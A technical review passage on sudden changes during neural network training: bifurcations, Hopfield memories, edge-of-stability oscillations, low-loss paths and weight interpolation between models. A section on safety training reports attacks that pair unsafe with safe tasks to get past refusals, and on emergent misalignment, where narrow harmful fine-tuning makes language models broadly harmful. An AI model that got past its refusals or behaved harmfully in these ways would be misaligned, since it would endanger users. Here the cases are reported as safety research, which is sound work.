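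The corner makes fixed points easy to compute, because the equation is linear once the sign of every neuron's activity is known. The search algorithm, SCYFI, guesses the signs, solves the linear equation and checks whether the solution has them. If not, it uses the solution's signs as the next guess. With h = −0.1 in the example, guessing "positive" gives −0.2 and guessing "negative" gives 0.2. Neither solution has the guessed sign, so there is no fixed point.

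A cycle of k steps in a network of M neurons has about 2^(Mk) possible sign patterns, which is over a million for a 10-step cycle in two neurons. In tests with two neurons, the number of patterns SCYFI had to try grew only linearly with cycle length. SCYFI can still miss solutions, but unlike basic continuation, it can find ones not connected to a known branch. It treats each set of weights separately and infers a bifurcation when a solution appears, disappears or changes stability between one set and the next.

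To compare bifurcations with loss jumps, Eisenmann and colleagues first trained two parameters of a network to reproduce a 16-step cycle. They drew the bifurcation curves in the plane of the two parameters, and the loss jumped as soon as training crossed one. They then trained a network with 272 parameters on the recorded voltage of a rodent brain cell. The network already imitated the cell's spikes quite well when the loss jumped. Using SCYFI, they found that a degenerate transcritical bifurcation had occurred, which sent the activity towards minus infinity and destroyed the learned behavior.

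These jumps were selected, so they do not show what share of all loss jumps are bifurcations. Eisenmann and colleagues mention an earlier study in which Ribeiro and colleagues looked for a link between bifurcations and jumps in performance and did not find one.

Some of these bifurcations can be avoided. Generalized teacher forcing replaces a fraction α of the network's activity with an estimate from the data at every training step. This multiplies the influence of the previous activity by 1−α. If the weight matrices have a combined size of 1.25, any α above 0.2 brings the product of that size and 1−α below 1, and Eisenmann and colleagues prove that this rules out the degenerate transcritical bifurcation. In one test, the loss jumped sharply several times when a network was trained without teacher forcing, but the loss curve was smooth with α = 0.1.

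### Memories that appear and vanish

The Hopfield network that Essex and colleagues studied has a smooth equation. With the weights frozen at time t of learning, the activity of neuron i follows

dxᵢ/dt′ = −xᵢ + g Σⱼ F(ωᵢⱼ(t)) F(xⱼ),

where g = 0.3, F is an S-shaped function with slope 1.4 at zero, and t′ is the time over which the activity settles. Each pair of the 81 neurons shares one weight, 3,240 in all. The network learned six random patterns of +1s and −1s, shown in turn for 12 time units each, over 6,000 time units. A stable fixed point of the activity counts as a memory of a pattern if the activity settles there when it starts at or near that pattern.

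For a given sequence of patterns and starting point, t determines every weight, so it can serve as the single parameter of a bifurcation diagram. Essex and colleagues solved for the fixed points at many values of t and joined the results with smooth curves.

At first the only fixed point is zero activity. It loses stability when the largest eigenvalue of the matrix F(ωᵢⱼ) reaches 1/(0.3 × 1.4) = 2.38. While the network is seeing its first pattern, all the weights have nearly the same size, and the eigenvalue is about 80 × 1.4 times that size. It therefore reaches 2.38 when their size reaches about 0.021. The weights grow towards ±1 with a time constant of 300, so this should happen at about t = 6.6. Essex and colleagues found a pitchfork bifurcation at t = 6.5, which created two stable states.

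After that, folds created the new memories, two at t = 22.88 and four more at about t = 35.9. Each fold produced a stable state and a saddle. The folds come in pairs because the equation is unchanged when every activity changes sign. Every stable state therefore has a mirror image, which may be a spurious memory that matches none of the patterns.

Folds also destroyed memories. Between t = 508.9 and t = 509.0, two stable states collided with saddles and disappeared, after the largest eigenvalue at each had approached zero. Shortly after t = 522, two new stable states appeared elsewhere. By the end of training, four patterns had their own memories and the other two shared one. With a different set of six random patterns, every pattern got its own memory.

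At t = 6,000, Essex and colleagues switched the network to a new set of patterns. About 65 time units later, an old memory and its mirror image vanished in another pair of folds. Catastrophic forgetting, the sudden loss of old knowledge during new training, therefore had the same mechanism in this network as forgetting during training on a single set.

In a network of three neurons, they could show that learning and forgetting are crossings of the same boundary. Because this network has only three weights, they could map the whole surface on which the pitchfork bifurcation occurs, using the continuation program XPPAUT. The weights crossed this surface at about t = 48, 52 and 79, where the network gained two stable states, lost them and gained them again. In the 81-neuron network, they computed only one cross-section of a fold surface, varying three weights and fixing the rest. They observed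 the folds in this larger network directly, but inferred that it forgets when its weights cross an earlier boundary in the opposite direction.

SCYFI and the Hopfield analysis work because the network's activity obeys an explicit equation with few unknowns. Checking stability in a network with 3,240 weights requires only the eigenvalues of an 81 × 81 matrix, because training supplies the path through the weights. A transformer, the usual architecture of language models, passes its activity through a fixed number of layers and then stops, so it has no resting state to solve for. Nobody has shown that a refusal corresponds to a fixed point of a language model's activity.

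### Oscillations at the edge of stability

The best-studied candidate for a bifurcation during training itself occurs when the curvature reaches its upper limit, 2/η. Each step of gradient descent multiplies a deviation q by 1 − ηh, where h is the curvature. This factor is 1 at a fold and −1 at the upper limit, where the deviation alternates between q and −q, repeating every two steps. This is a period-doubling bifurcation, also called a flip. If the loss is exactly quadratic, the oscillation stays the same size at the limit and grows without bound above it.

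Continuation of ∇L = 0 would not detect this point, because the minimum still exists and the Hessian is still invertible. To detect it, the program would have to compare the Hessian's largest eigenvalue with 2/η. To follow the oscillation, it would also need to solve for weights that return to their starting values after two updates.

Song and Yun (2023), in *Trajectory Alignment*, show how the curvature can stay near 2/η without training diverging, as Cohen and colleagues had observed. Their example has two weights and the loss

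L(x, y) = ln cosh(xy).

Every point with x = 0 is a minimum, with curvature y². If η = 0.08, the limit is 25, so the minimum loses stability when y exceeds 5. If y² = 30, x alternates between 0.144 and −0.144 instead of diverging, because the loss is flatter than a quadratic away from the minimum. Each update also lowers y by 0.0076, which brings the curvature from 30 down to 29.92. The oscillation thus slowly reduces the curvature and dies out as y approaches 5.

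Song and Yun found that runs from different starting points followed the same curve, the bifurcation diagram of x with y as the parameter. In larger networks, they replaced x with the error on a single training example and y with 2/η divided by the squared size of the output's gradient. The runs lined up again, more closely in networks 256 neurons wide than in those 64 wide. Their proofs cover a two-layer linear network and a single nonlinear neuron, each trained on one example.

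Gan (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, extends this picture to losses with many connected minima. The weights oscillate across the surface of minima and drift along it towards lower curvature. For a loss f with one weight, small oscillations just above the limit are stable if

3(f‴)² − f″f⁗ > 0

at the minimum. For ln cosh this expression equals 2. For θ²/2 + θ⁴/4, which gets steeper away from its minimum, it is −6, so oscillations above the limit grow instead. Gan proves that gradient descent can converge even when η is exactly at the limit, provided that it starts close enough, the many-weight version of this condition holds and the curvature changes along the surface.

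The proof assumes that a single direction has the largest curvature. In Farid's small single-block transformer, two to six curvatures exceeded the limit at once, and at each step the direction of largest curvature was nearly perpendicular to the previous step's. Theories based on one oscillating direction do not describe this case.

Farid trained the same transformer with 56 step sizes and three random seeds, using the full data set at every step. At step sizes below η = 0.05, the loss alternated up and down at almost every step, as expected from period doubling. The oscillation became less regular at larger step sizes, and training diverged at the largest ones. Farid could not distinguish periods longer than two, so the experiment does not establish the full series of doublings that leads to chaos in simpler systems.

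The edge of stability is therefore a poor explanation for a sudden change in behavior. Gradient descent can stay near it for much of training, and crossing it produces an oscillation that training often keeps bounded.

### Long plateaus and vanished fixed points

Some networks make almost no progress for a long time and then learn a task abruptly. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, explain one such case with a single activity κ that follows

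dκ/dt = r + κ².

For negative r there are two fixed points, which meet at r = 0 and vanish. For small positive r, the activity still slows down near κ = 0, an effect called the "ghost" of the vanished pair. Activity that starts at κ = 0 takes π/(2√r) to escape, which is about 16 for r = 0.01 and about 157 for r = 0.0001.

A network can use this delay as a timer. Dinc and colleagues trained r to keep the output at 0 until time T and then at 1 until time 2T. For T = 100, the right value is r = 0.000247. They started at ten times that value, where the activity escapes at time 32 and the loss is 68. The gradient there is 1/32 as large as at the solution. Under the update rule with their learning rate of 10⁻¹⁰, the loss should still be 64 after 770 epochs and 50 after about 1,390, then fall to almost zero within another 150. They observed the drop at around epoch 1,500.

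There was no bifurcation, since r was positive throughout. The ghost slowed the network's activity, and the training plateau came from the weak gradient. (Farid's survey lists this result under training, although the ghost lies in the activity and not in the weights.)

Too large a learning rate can stop training by pushing r below a quarter of its correct value. The output then never switches on before time 2T, so the loss is the same for every smaller r and the gradient is zero. With this loss, the largest usable learning rate is proportional to T⁻⁵, so doubling the delay reduces it by a factor of 32.

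Dinc and colleagues found the same pattern in networks of 100 neurons with rank-one recurrent weight matrices. At a moderate learning rate, the loss dropped abruptly while the network kept a single fixed point. A higher rate caused a fold in the activity, after which the network could not recover.

A rank-two network was trained to remember one of two cues and report it after a delay. Its loss dropped twice during training. The first drop came with a bifurcation that created two stable states, which let the network distinguish the cues, though it answered too early. The second came with two ghosts, one for each cue, which delayed the answers. The two drops looked similar but had different causes, which could be identified only from the changes in the network's activity.

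A ghost in the weights could slow training directly, though Dinc and colleagues did not study this. In the earlier cubic example, the left-hand minimum vanishes at λ = 0.385. With λ = 0.4, gradient descent from θ = −1 with a step size of 0.01 takes roughly 1,800 steps to get past the place where the minimum used to be. With λ = 0.386, it takes roughly 7,100. The delay grows roughly in proportion to 1/√(λ − 0.385) as λ approaches the fold from above. In fine-tuning, such a plateau would likewise get longer as the data mixture approached the fold, and a developer could test for this by training at several mixtures.

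### What has been established for language models

Farid reviewed about 200 papers on how ideas from dynamics apply to language models. The survey considers the passage of activity through the layers, training and text generation separately. It marks each result as proved in a simplified model, measured in trained networks or conjectured. These are the entries most relevant to sudden changes:

| Idea | Passage through layers | Training | Text generation |
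|---|---|---|---|
| Linear stability | Proved and measured | Measured at the edge of stability | Measured |
| Period doubling | No study found | Proved in minimal models; two-step oscillation measured in a small transformer | Measured in a continuous version of generation |
| Saddles and ghosts | No study found | Saddles measured; ghosts proved | No study found |
| Phase transitions | No study found | Proved and measured | Measured as sampling temperature varies |
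| Basins of attraction | Measured | Measured | Conjectured |
| Escape caused by noise | No study found | Proved | Proved and measured for repetition loops |

One phase transition in training is grokking, in which test accuracy jumps long after the network has fitted its training data. Another is the formation of induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue patterns seen earlier in the text. Measuring one of these transitions does not establish that a solution of the training equation has folded or lost stability.

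Repetition loops are the closest thing in language models to the stable states of a Hopfield network. When GPT-2 always chose the most likely next word, it ended up repeating itself on 37 of 40 prompts. Random sampling lets the model leave a loop, and a higher sampling temperature makes it pick less likely words more often. The median probability of staying in a loop until the end of a 320-token text fell from 0.89 at a temperature of 0.31 to 0.06 at 0.75.

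The position of this apparent threshold depends on how long the model runs. The temperature at which half the loops survive fell from 0.67 for one repetition to 0.40 for 1,024. Each loop's probability of escape varies smoothly with temperature, so the survival rate changes steeply but without a bifurcation.

The survey leaves open what causes loss spikes when companies train large models. The cause could be crossing the stability limit, escaping from a minimum or a "catapult", in which the weights bounce out of a steep part of a valley and settle in a flatter part. In Farid's two-weight example of a catapult, the loss rises from 0.064 to 0.66 within two steps and then decays, while the curvature falls from 2.74 to 2.01, just below the limit of 2.11.

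Another open problem is whether loss spikes, grokking or the formation of induction heads are preceded by warning signs. Farid proposes looking for larger and longer-lasting fluctuations in the loss and gradient size, using training runs where the transition step is already known.

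## What do low-loss paths between trained models show?

Two networks trained from different random starts usually end up with very different weights, and the models halfway between them usually perform badly. Since 2018, researchers have found curved paths between such networks along which the loss stays low. λ is fixed along such a path, so the same loss function applies to every model on it. The path resembles a solution branch in being a continuous curve of models that all perform well, but each point on a branch solves a different training problem.

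### Loss barriers

The loss barrier between models A and B is the rise in loss along a path above the level expected from its endpoints. For a straight line, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, define it as the largest value, over all λ from 0 to 1, of

L((1−λ)A + λB) − [(1−λ)L(A) + λL(B)].

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite et al., 2019) uses classification error instead of loss and subtracts the average of the two endpoint errors. The choice of baseline doesn't matter if both models perform equally well. But if the loss rises in a straight line from 0.2 at A to 1.0 at B, the first baseline gives a barrier of zero and the average gives 0.4. The baselines can easily disagree in fine-tuning, where the original and final models may have very different losses on the same data.

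### Finding a curved path

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, keep A and B fixed and train a third set of weights, θ, which bends the path between them. One of their paths is a quadratic Bézier curve,

φ(t) = (1−t)²A + 2t(1−t)θ + t²B,

with t running from 0 to 1. The other is a polygonal chain, which goes straight from A to θ and then straight from θ to B. At each training step, the program picks a random t, computes the loss of the model at φ(t), and adjusts θ to reduce it. Over many steps, this lowers the average loss along the path.

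Here is an example with two weights:

L_old = (x² + y² − 1)².

Every point on the circle of radius 1 is a minimum. The straight line between the minima A = (−1, 0) and B = (1, 0) passes through (0, 0), where the loss is 1. The Bézier curves from A to B with the lowest average loss have θ = (0, 2.12) and θ = (0, −2.12). The first stays close to the top half of the circle and the second to the bottom half, and the loss never exceeds 0.05 on either.

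Garipov and colleagues found that test error reached 90% on the straight line between two VGG-16 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing among the dataset's ten classes. Along curved paths between the classifiers, training loss and test error stayed nearly constant. These low-loss paths were not unique, since two polygonal chains between a single pair of VGG-16 networks had bends 29.6 units apart, while the networks were 50 units apart.

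*Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) reached the same conclusion with a chain-of-states method from chemistry. The method places a row of models on the straight line between A and B and moves each one to reduce its loss, but only at right angles to the path, so that the models don't drift towards the ends. It also keeps them evenly spaced and adds more where the loss between neighbors is higher than expected. For ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, the training loss rose from 0.016 at the ends to 0.032 at the highest point of the path, and the test error rose from 8.5% to 8.9%. The barriers were larger on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. There, the training loss of ResNet-56 rose from 0.043 to 0.298, compared with about 4.6 for an untrained network.

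Draxler and colleagues suggest that spare capacity makes these paths possible. If two hidden neurons in a network need to exchange roles and both change at once, the network makes mistakes on the way. A third neuron can keep the network's answers correct throughout by temporarily taking over the second neuron's role. With its output switched off, the second neuron then becomes a copy of the first and replaces it. Finally, the first neuron takes over the second's old role from the third.

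### Straight paths and shared training

Two models are linearly mode connected if the barrier on the straight line between them is close to zero. Frankle and colleagues tested when this happens by training a network for k steps, making two copies, and finishing each copy's training with a different random data order. They measured the error at 30 points on the line between the trained copies and counted them as connected if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points.

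With k = 0, only a small network for handwritten digits passed. In the larger image classifiers, error along the path between the copies rose to the level of random guessing, even though both started from identical weights. But the copies became connected if they shared the first 3% of training for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, or the first 20% for ResNet-50 on the much larger ImageNet dataset. The result for ResNet-20 was the same when the copies trained for the full number of steps after separating, so shorter separate training does not explain the connection.

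Straight low-loss paths are likely in fine-tuning because the original model has already completed a long training run. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues note in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) that ordinary fine-tuning often produces a model linearly connected to the original. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) reports that networks trained separately from the start typically need their weights aligned before a straight path between them has low loss.

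### Permuting hidden units

Alignment is necessary because many different settings of the weights compute the same function. Take a network with two hidden units,

f(x) = ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x).

With weights (1, −1), the two-unit network computes the absolute value of x. With weights (−1, 1), it computes the same function, because the two units have swapped places. But averaging the two sets of weights gives (0, 0), and the network then outputs zero for every input. Swapping the units of the second network before averaging removes this loss barrier.

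*Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) describes a conjecture from 2022 that independently trained networks all lie in a single low-loss basin after a suitable permutation. Theus and colleagues note that a formal proof has been hard to find. Their experiments suggest that permutations are not enough for transformers, which have other symmetries. For example, an attention head compares words by multiplying "query" and "key" vectors, so the key weights can cancel any invertible matrix applied to the query weights. The weights that read and write the vectors passing between layers can also absorb a rotation of those vectors.

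Theus and colleagues first match the two models by making their weights as similar as possible. They then adjust the alignment by gradient descent to lower the loss of the models in between. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, transform both models instead of one and apply the method to Pythia, a family of open language models. The table gives the loss barriers:

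| Models | Source | No alignment | Matching by weights | Learned alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Theus and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2 | Theus and colleagues | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | Li and Shen | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 410 million | Li and Shen | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | Li and Shen | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

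A barrier of 0.18 raises perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by about 20%. The barrier stayed low for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model but was much higher for OLMo-7B, a similarly sized language model. Li and Shen suggest that training data, initialization or optimization may explain the difference. The search may also have failed to find the best alignment. Li and Shen prove that anything achievable by transforming both models is also achievable by transforming only one, yet transforming both reduced the barrier for the 160-million-parameter model from 0.27 to 0.18. The improvement therefore comes from an easier search, and a better search might reduce the remaining barriers too.

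### What a path means for continuation

The circle example shows why a low-loss path is not a solution branch. Suppose fine-tuning adds a second loss,

L_new = ½((x − 1)² + y²),

which is lowest at B. As before, λ is the share of new data. At λ = 0, the whole circle consists of minima. For any larger λ, B is the only minimum. The stationary point that starts at A moves to (−0.997, 0) at λ = 0.01, where the curvature in y is −0.01, so it is already a saddle. It remains a saddle until its branch folds at λ = 0.5, without ever reaching B. The two models lie on different branches even though a path of zero loss joins them at λ = 0.

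The example also shows that the path training takes depends on the data. With 1% new data, gradient descent moves slowly around the circle to B after a slight push off the saddle, and L_old stays below 0.0001 throughout. If training switches completely to the new data, it goes straight from A to B through (0, 0), where L_old is 1. This barrier in the old loss does not stop training because the new loss has no barrier along that path.

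So the trained solution can be sensitive to λ even when barriers are low. If a developer trains to convergence at each λ, starting from A, x jumps from −1 to 1 as soon as λ exceeds zero. At λ = 0, the curvature along the circle is zero, so the implicit function theorem doesn't apply. Draxler and colleagues conclude from their flat paths that real networks also have directions of very low curvature, beyond those that come from simply rescaling the weights.

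Where a barrier exists, its height could help locate a fold. The highest point on a fully converged chain of states is a stationary point of the loss. In the earlier cubic example, this point is the unstable solution between the two minima. It lies above the left-hand minimum by 0.25 at λ = 0, 0.08 at λ = 0.2 and 0.007 at λ = 0.35, and the height reaches zero at the fold. A developer could measure this height at several data mixtures, but Draxler and colleagues found that computing one path takes about as much computation as training the network.

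Hernandes and colleagues trained each of their spin-chain networks at its own value of the physical parameter, so these networks are closer to a solution branch. When they projected the weights onto three principal components, the weights traced a helix as the parameter varied in both of their systems. They take the shared shape as a sign that the training scheme itself produces common patterns, which is another reason not to treat every feature of the weights as evidence of a transition in the physical system.

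### Models that rely on different cues

Lubana and colleagues asked whether low-loss paths exist between models that reach the same answers in different ways. They added a small box to each CIFAR-10 image, at a position that indicated the correct class. A ResNet-18 trained on these images learned to classify them by the box, while another trained on images without boxes learned to recognize the objects. The researchers then moved the boxes to random positions to tell the two models apart, which ruined the first model's accuracy but did not affect the second's.

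Quadratic low-loss paths between the two kinds of model were easy to find, but no straight ones existed, even after permuting the hidden units. At some point on each quadratic path the model must stop relying on the box, but the loss used to define the path doesn't show where.

Lubana and colleagues conjecture from such experiments that two models must rely on different cues if no straight low-loss path connects them after allowing for symmetries. They prove this for a simplified network with one hidden layer. Models that rely on different cues can still be connected by such a path. In a linear model, for example, any mixture of two perfect solutions is also perfect, whatever cues each uses. A loss barrier between the original and fine-tuned models is therefore evidence that fine-tuning changed how the model works, but the absence of a barrier does not prove that nothing changed.

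Their fine-tuning experiments fit the conjecture. They took models trained on images with boxes and continued training them on images without boxes. At small and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned model usually remained linearly connected to the original and kept relying on the box. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the model started to ignore the box.

They also designed a training method that deliberately creates a barrier. It penalizes the model unless the loss on the straight line back to the original model is close to 1, and it pushes the model to represent images the same way with and without boxes. The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning at a small learning rate. In both cases, 60% of the original training images had boxes, and fine-tuning used 2,500 images without them.

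| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.8% | 74.1% |
| Box in a random position | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| Correct box, but the wrong object | 90.1% | 8.75% |

In the last row, an answer counts as correct if it matches the box, so a model that ignores the box should score about 10%. The two models are almost equally accurate on images without boxes, so testing only on those images would not reveal that one model still follows the box whenever it is there.

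### Safety training and emergent misalignment

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) found a similar difference between models with safety training. They used a transformer with about three million parameters and an artificial language in which each prompt combines tasks with a text to perform them on. Some combinations count as unsafe, and safety training teaches the model to answer these with a fixed "null" symbol that represents a refusal.

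Starting from the same model, they compared three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give the null answer. Direct preference optimization trains it to prefer the null answer to the unsafe one. Unlearning rewards the null answer and also penalizes the unsafe one. At the higher of two learning rates, all three models gave the null answer to at least 99.6% of ordinary unsafe prompts. But an attack that paired an unsafe task with a safe one succeeded 88.1% of the time against the supervised model, 31.5% against the preference-trained model and 27.1% against the unlearning model. (Two other attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time against all three.)

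Jain and colleagues then interpolated between the weights of these models. All three were linearly connected, and accuracy on safe prompts stayed high along the paths. The success rate of attacks fell gradually from the supervised model towards the unlearning model. The models were therefore in the same loss basin but differed greatly in how well they resisted attack. The result shows that this is possible in a small model, but full-sized chat models may behave differently.

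Behavior can also stay constant along a line between two models. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* compared language models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on different narrow harmful tasks. The models' weight updates pointed in similar directions, and models interpolated between two tasks were consistently harmful.

A shared direction would be enough to explain this. Suppose harmful behavior depends on how far the weights have moved along one direction, and both fine-tuned models have moved one unit along it. Then every weighted average of the two has also moved one unit, because (1−λ) × 1 + λ × 1 = 1. Both endpoints are already harmful, so the line between them does not cross the point where harmful behavior begins. Finding that point requires a path that starts from a harmless model.

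### Why loss can miss a change in behavior

The loss is an average over the training data, so it can stay low even if the model fails on rare inputs. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) connected independently trained models that add numbers modulo 97. Along one of the connecting paths, the loss stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy above 99.85%. But an average loss of 0.0015 could come from a loss of 1.5 on one example in a thousand and zero on all the others. At a loss of 1.5, the model gives the right answer a probability of only 22%.

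In a language model, a change in refusals can be even harder to detect from the loss. Suppose one in 10,000 tokens of the training data belongs to a refusal, and the loss on those tokens rises from 0.1 to 5, so refusals have practically disappeared. The average loss rises by only 0.0005, which would be easy to miss among the differences between batches. If the data contain no harmful requests, refusals do not affect the loss.

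Equally good models also often differ in their predictions. Draxler and colleagues found that at most 70% of the test images that one of their ResNets or DenseNets misclassified were also misclassified by another. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of a network at one end of a path with those of a second network further along. When the second network was only 40% of the way along the path, averaging reduced the test error as much as it did with the two endpoints, so the second network was making different mistakes from the first despite its similar loss.

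The loss can also be high on the straight line between two networks that behave identically. For example, the network halfway between the two absolute-value networks fails on every input except zero. A high barrier on a straight line may therefore come only from how the hidden units are arranged.

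## How does behavior change on a straight line between two models?

The loss doesn't always reflect a change in behavior, so several groups have measured behavior directly at points along a line between two models. Weight interpolation makes this easy because the models in between need no training.

### From direct answers to explicit reasoning

In *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a sudden change in behavior on the line between two versions of Qwen3-4B, an open language model with four billion parameters. The Instruct version (λ = 0) answers directly. The Thinking version (λ = 1) writes its reasoning, then a special marker, then the answer. Wu and colleagues counted a response as explicit reasoning if it contained the marker.

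The researchers collected 64 answers to each of the 30 problems in AIME'25, a mathematics competition. They also collected 8 answers to each of about 500 prompts in IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as word limits.

| λ | AIME'25 explicit reasoning | AIME'25 accuracy | AIME'25 tokens | IFEval explicit reasoning | IFEval accuracy | IFEval tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
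| 0 | 0% | 46.6% | 15,097 | 0% | 83.5% | 1,174 |
| 0.2 | 0% | 52.2% | 16,794 | 0% | 79.7% | 4,933 |
| 0.4 | 1.4% | 55.8% | 12,448 | 1.6% | 70.2% | 6,492 |
| 0.5 | 59.6% | 62.5% | 11,189 | 69.9% | 68.8% | 2,932 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 71.0% | 12,681 | 99.6% | 85.9% | 1,445 |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 80.5% | 17,574 | 99.9% | 86.9% | 1,556 |
| 1 | 99.9% | 80.4% | 22,813 | 100% | 86.6% | 2,091 |

Almost all of the change in explicit reasoning happens between λ = 0.4 and λ = 0.6. Accuracy on AIME'25 changes more gradually. It also rises fastest in that interval, from 55.8% to 71.0%, but it rises by 9 points before λ = 0.4 and by another 9.5 after λ = 0.6.

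The jump looks much less abrupt in log-odds. On IFEval, the log-odds of explicit reasoning are −4.1 at λ = 0.4, 0.8 at 0.5 and 5.5 at 0.6, which is nearly a straight line. Extending the line through the first two points gives a share of 99.7% at λ = 0.6, where the measured value was 99.6%. The share of explicit reasoning rises from 10% to 90% over about a tenth of the path, much as in the earlier example of a steep readout on a smooth path.

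Where the jump occurs depends on the model and the prompts. In the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, explicit reasoning on AIME'25 was at 1.5% at λ = 0.55, 48.1% at 0.6 and 100% at 0.8. On IFEval, the same model was already at 34.2% at λ = 0.55. Wu and colleagues place the transition between λ = 0.4 and 0.8 on the line between an Instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B and a reasoning model from the same family.

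The marker also misses some reasoning. Wu and colleagues show an answer from the model at λ = 0.4 to a question about whether it considers itself smart. The model writes a long paragraph weighing the options, as the Thinking model does, but then produces a special token intended for tool calls instead of the marker, so the answer is counted as having no explicit reasoning. The token counts suggest that this was common, since IFEval answers at λ = 0.4 were more than five times as long as the Instruct model's. Part of the jump may therefore reflect a change in how the model ends its reasoning, rather than in whether it reasons.

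### Changing only some of the layers

Wu and colleagues also interpolated only some of the 4B model's 36 layers, at λ = 0.8, and kept the Instruct weights in the rest. These are the results on AIME'25:

| Interpolated layers | Explicit reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 46.6% |
| First third | 0% | 42.5% |
| Middle third | 10.6% | 54.7% |
| Last third | 31.2% | 51.4% |
| First two thirds | 48.1% | 59.1% |
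| Last two thirds | 100% | 69.5% |
| All | 99.9% | 80.5% |

Interpolating all the layers together has a larger effect than the combined effects of interpolating each third separately. Separately, the thirds produce 0%, 10.6% and 31.2% explicit reasoning, a total of 41.8%, but together they produce 99.9%. Their separate effects on accuracy add up to a gain of 9 points, while interpolating all the layers gains 34.

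The effects on explicit reasoning could still be additive in log-odds. Suppose the Instruct model starts at −10, and the three thirds add 2.1, 7.9 and 9.2. The middle third alone then gives 11%, the last third 31%, the first two thirds 50% and the last two thirds 99.9%, all close to the measured values. Two changes that each have a modest effect can therefore have a very large effect together, without any special interaction between the layers. (This is only a weak test of the idea, because values near 0% and 100% fit a wide range of log-odds.)

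The result also depends on which part of each layer is left out. Leaving out the feed-forward parts reduced explicit reasoning to 0.7%. Leaving out the attention parts kept explicit reasoning at 99.9% but lowered accuracy to 71.5%.

If a developer changed the last two thirds of the layers first, instead of following the straight line, the whole jump would occur before the first third changed.

### Why a jump on the line is not a bifurcation

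The formula (1−λ)A + λB gives exactly one set of weights for each λ, so a straight line cannot contain a fold or produce hysteresis. For example, the model at λ = 0.5 has the same weights whether the developer approaches it from A or from B. The behavior curves measured while increasing and decreasing λ are therefore identical, apart from sampling noise.

The models between A and B also generally do not solve a training equation, so a zero eigenvalue of the Hessian there would not mean that a solution branch had ended. A jump in behavior on the line is therefore not in itself a bifurcation. It also does not rule out a bifurcation on the branch of trained solutions, because that branch passes through different weights.

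The rule for choosing tokens can add small discontinuities in behavior even when the weights and the model's probabilities vary smoothly. Wu and colleagues sampled from the interpolated models with a "top-p" of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach at least 95%. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the marker is the less likely one. At a probability of 4.9% the marker never appears, because the other token already reaches 95% alone, but at 5.1% it appears 5.1% of the time.

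### Memorized strings

Interpolation can also remove a behavior that fine-tuning added. In *Cheap Forgetting*, Pandey fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B with a LoRA adapter on text that contained 100 planted strings of 16 digits. The fully fine-tuned model (λ = 1) reproduced 97% of them. The model halfway between it and the original (λ = 0.5) reproduced none. Fine-tuning had raised the loss on held-out text from 2.20 to 2.39, and at the halfway point the loss was back to 2.20.

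With a LoRA adapter, the developer has to multiply the product of the two small matrices by λ. Multiplying each matrix by λ instead would scale the product by λ², so setting λ to 0.5 would give the model that belongs at 0.25.

The fall from 97% to 0% may exaggerate how much memorization was lost, because extraction counts a string only if all 16 digits are right. If every digit had the same, independent chance of being right, 97% extraction would require 99.8% accuracy per digit. At 75% per digit, the model would reproduce only 1% of the strings, although its accuracy per digit would still be far above the 10% expected from random guessing. Measuring the probability the model gives each correct digit would show whether memorization declines gradually along the line.

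### Traits that change gradually

Many behaviors change gradually along the line. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, trained pairs of LoRA adapters for Llama-2-7B that shift its writing style in opposite directions, such as formal and informal. They interpolated between the two adapters in each pair and used a classifier to score the model's continuations of 1,000 writing prompts. Politeness, formality and simplicity rose roughly linearly. Sentiment and humor changed less near the ends and rose faster in the middle, but without a sharp jump.

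The scores also changed smoothly beyond the endpoints, down to about λ = −1 and up to about λ = 2. Further out, the scores became unpredictable and the quality of the text fell.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, interpolated between pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions and measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model, the calibration error on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, increased almost linearly from 0.024 at λ = 0 to 0.431 at λ = 0.9, rising by 0.036 to 0.054 with each tenth of the line. It rose by 0.102 over the last tenth, to 0.533.

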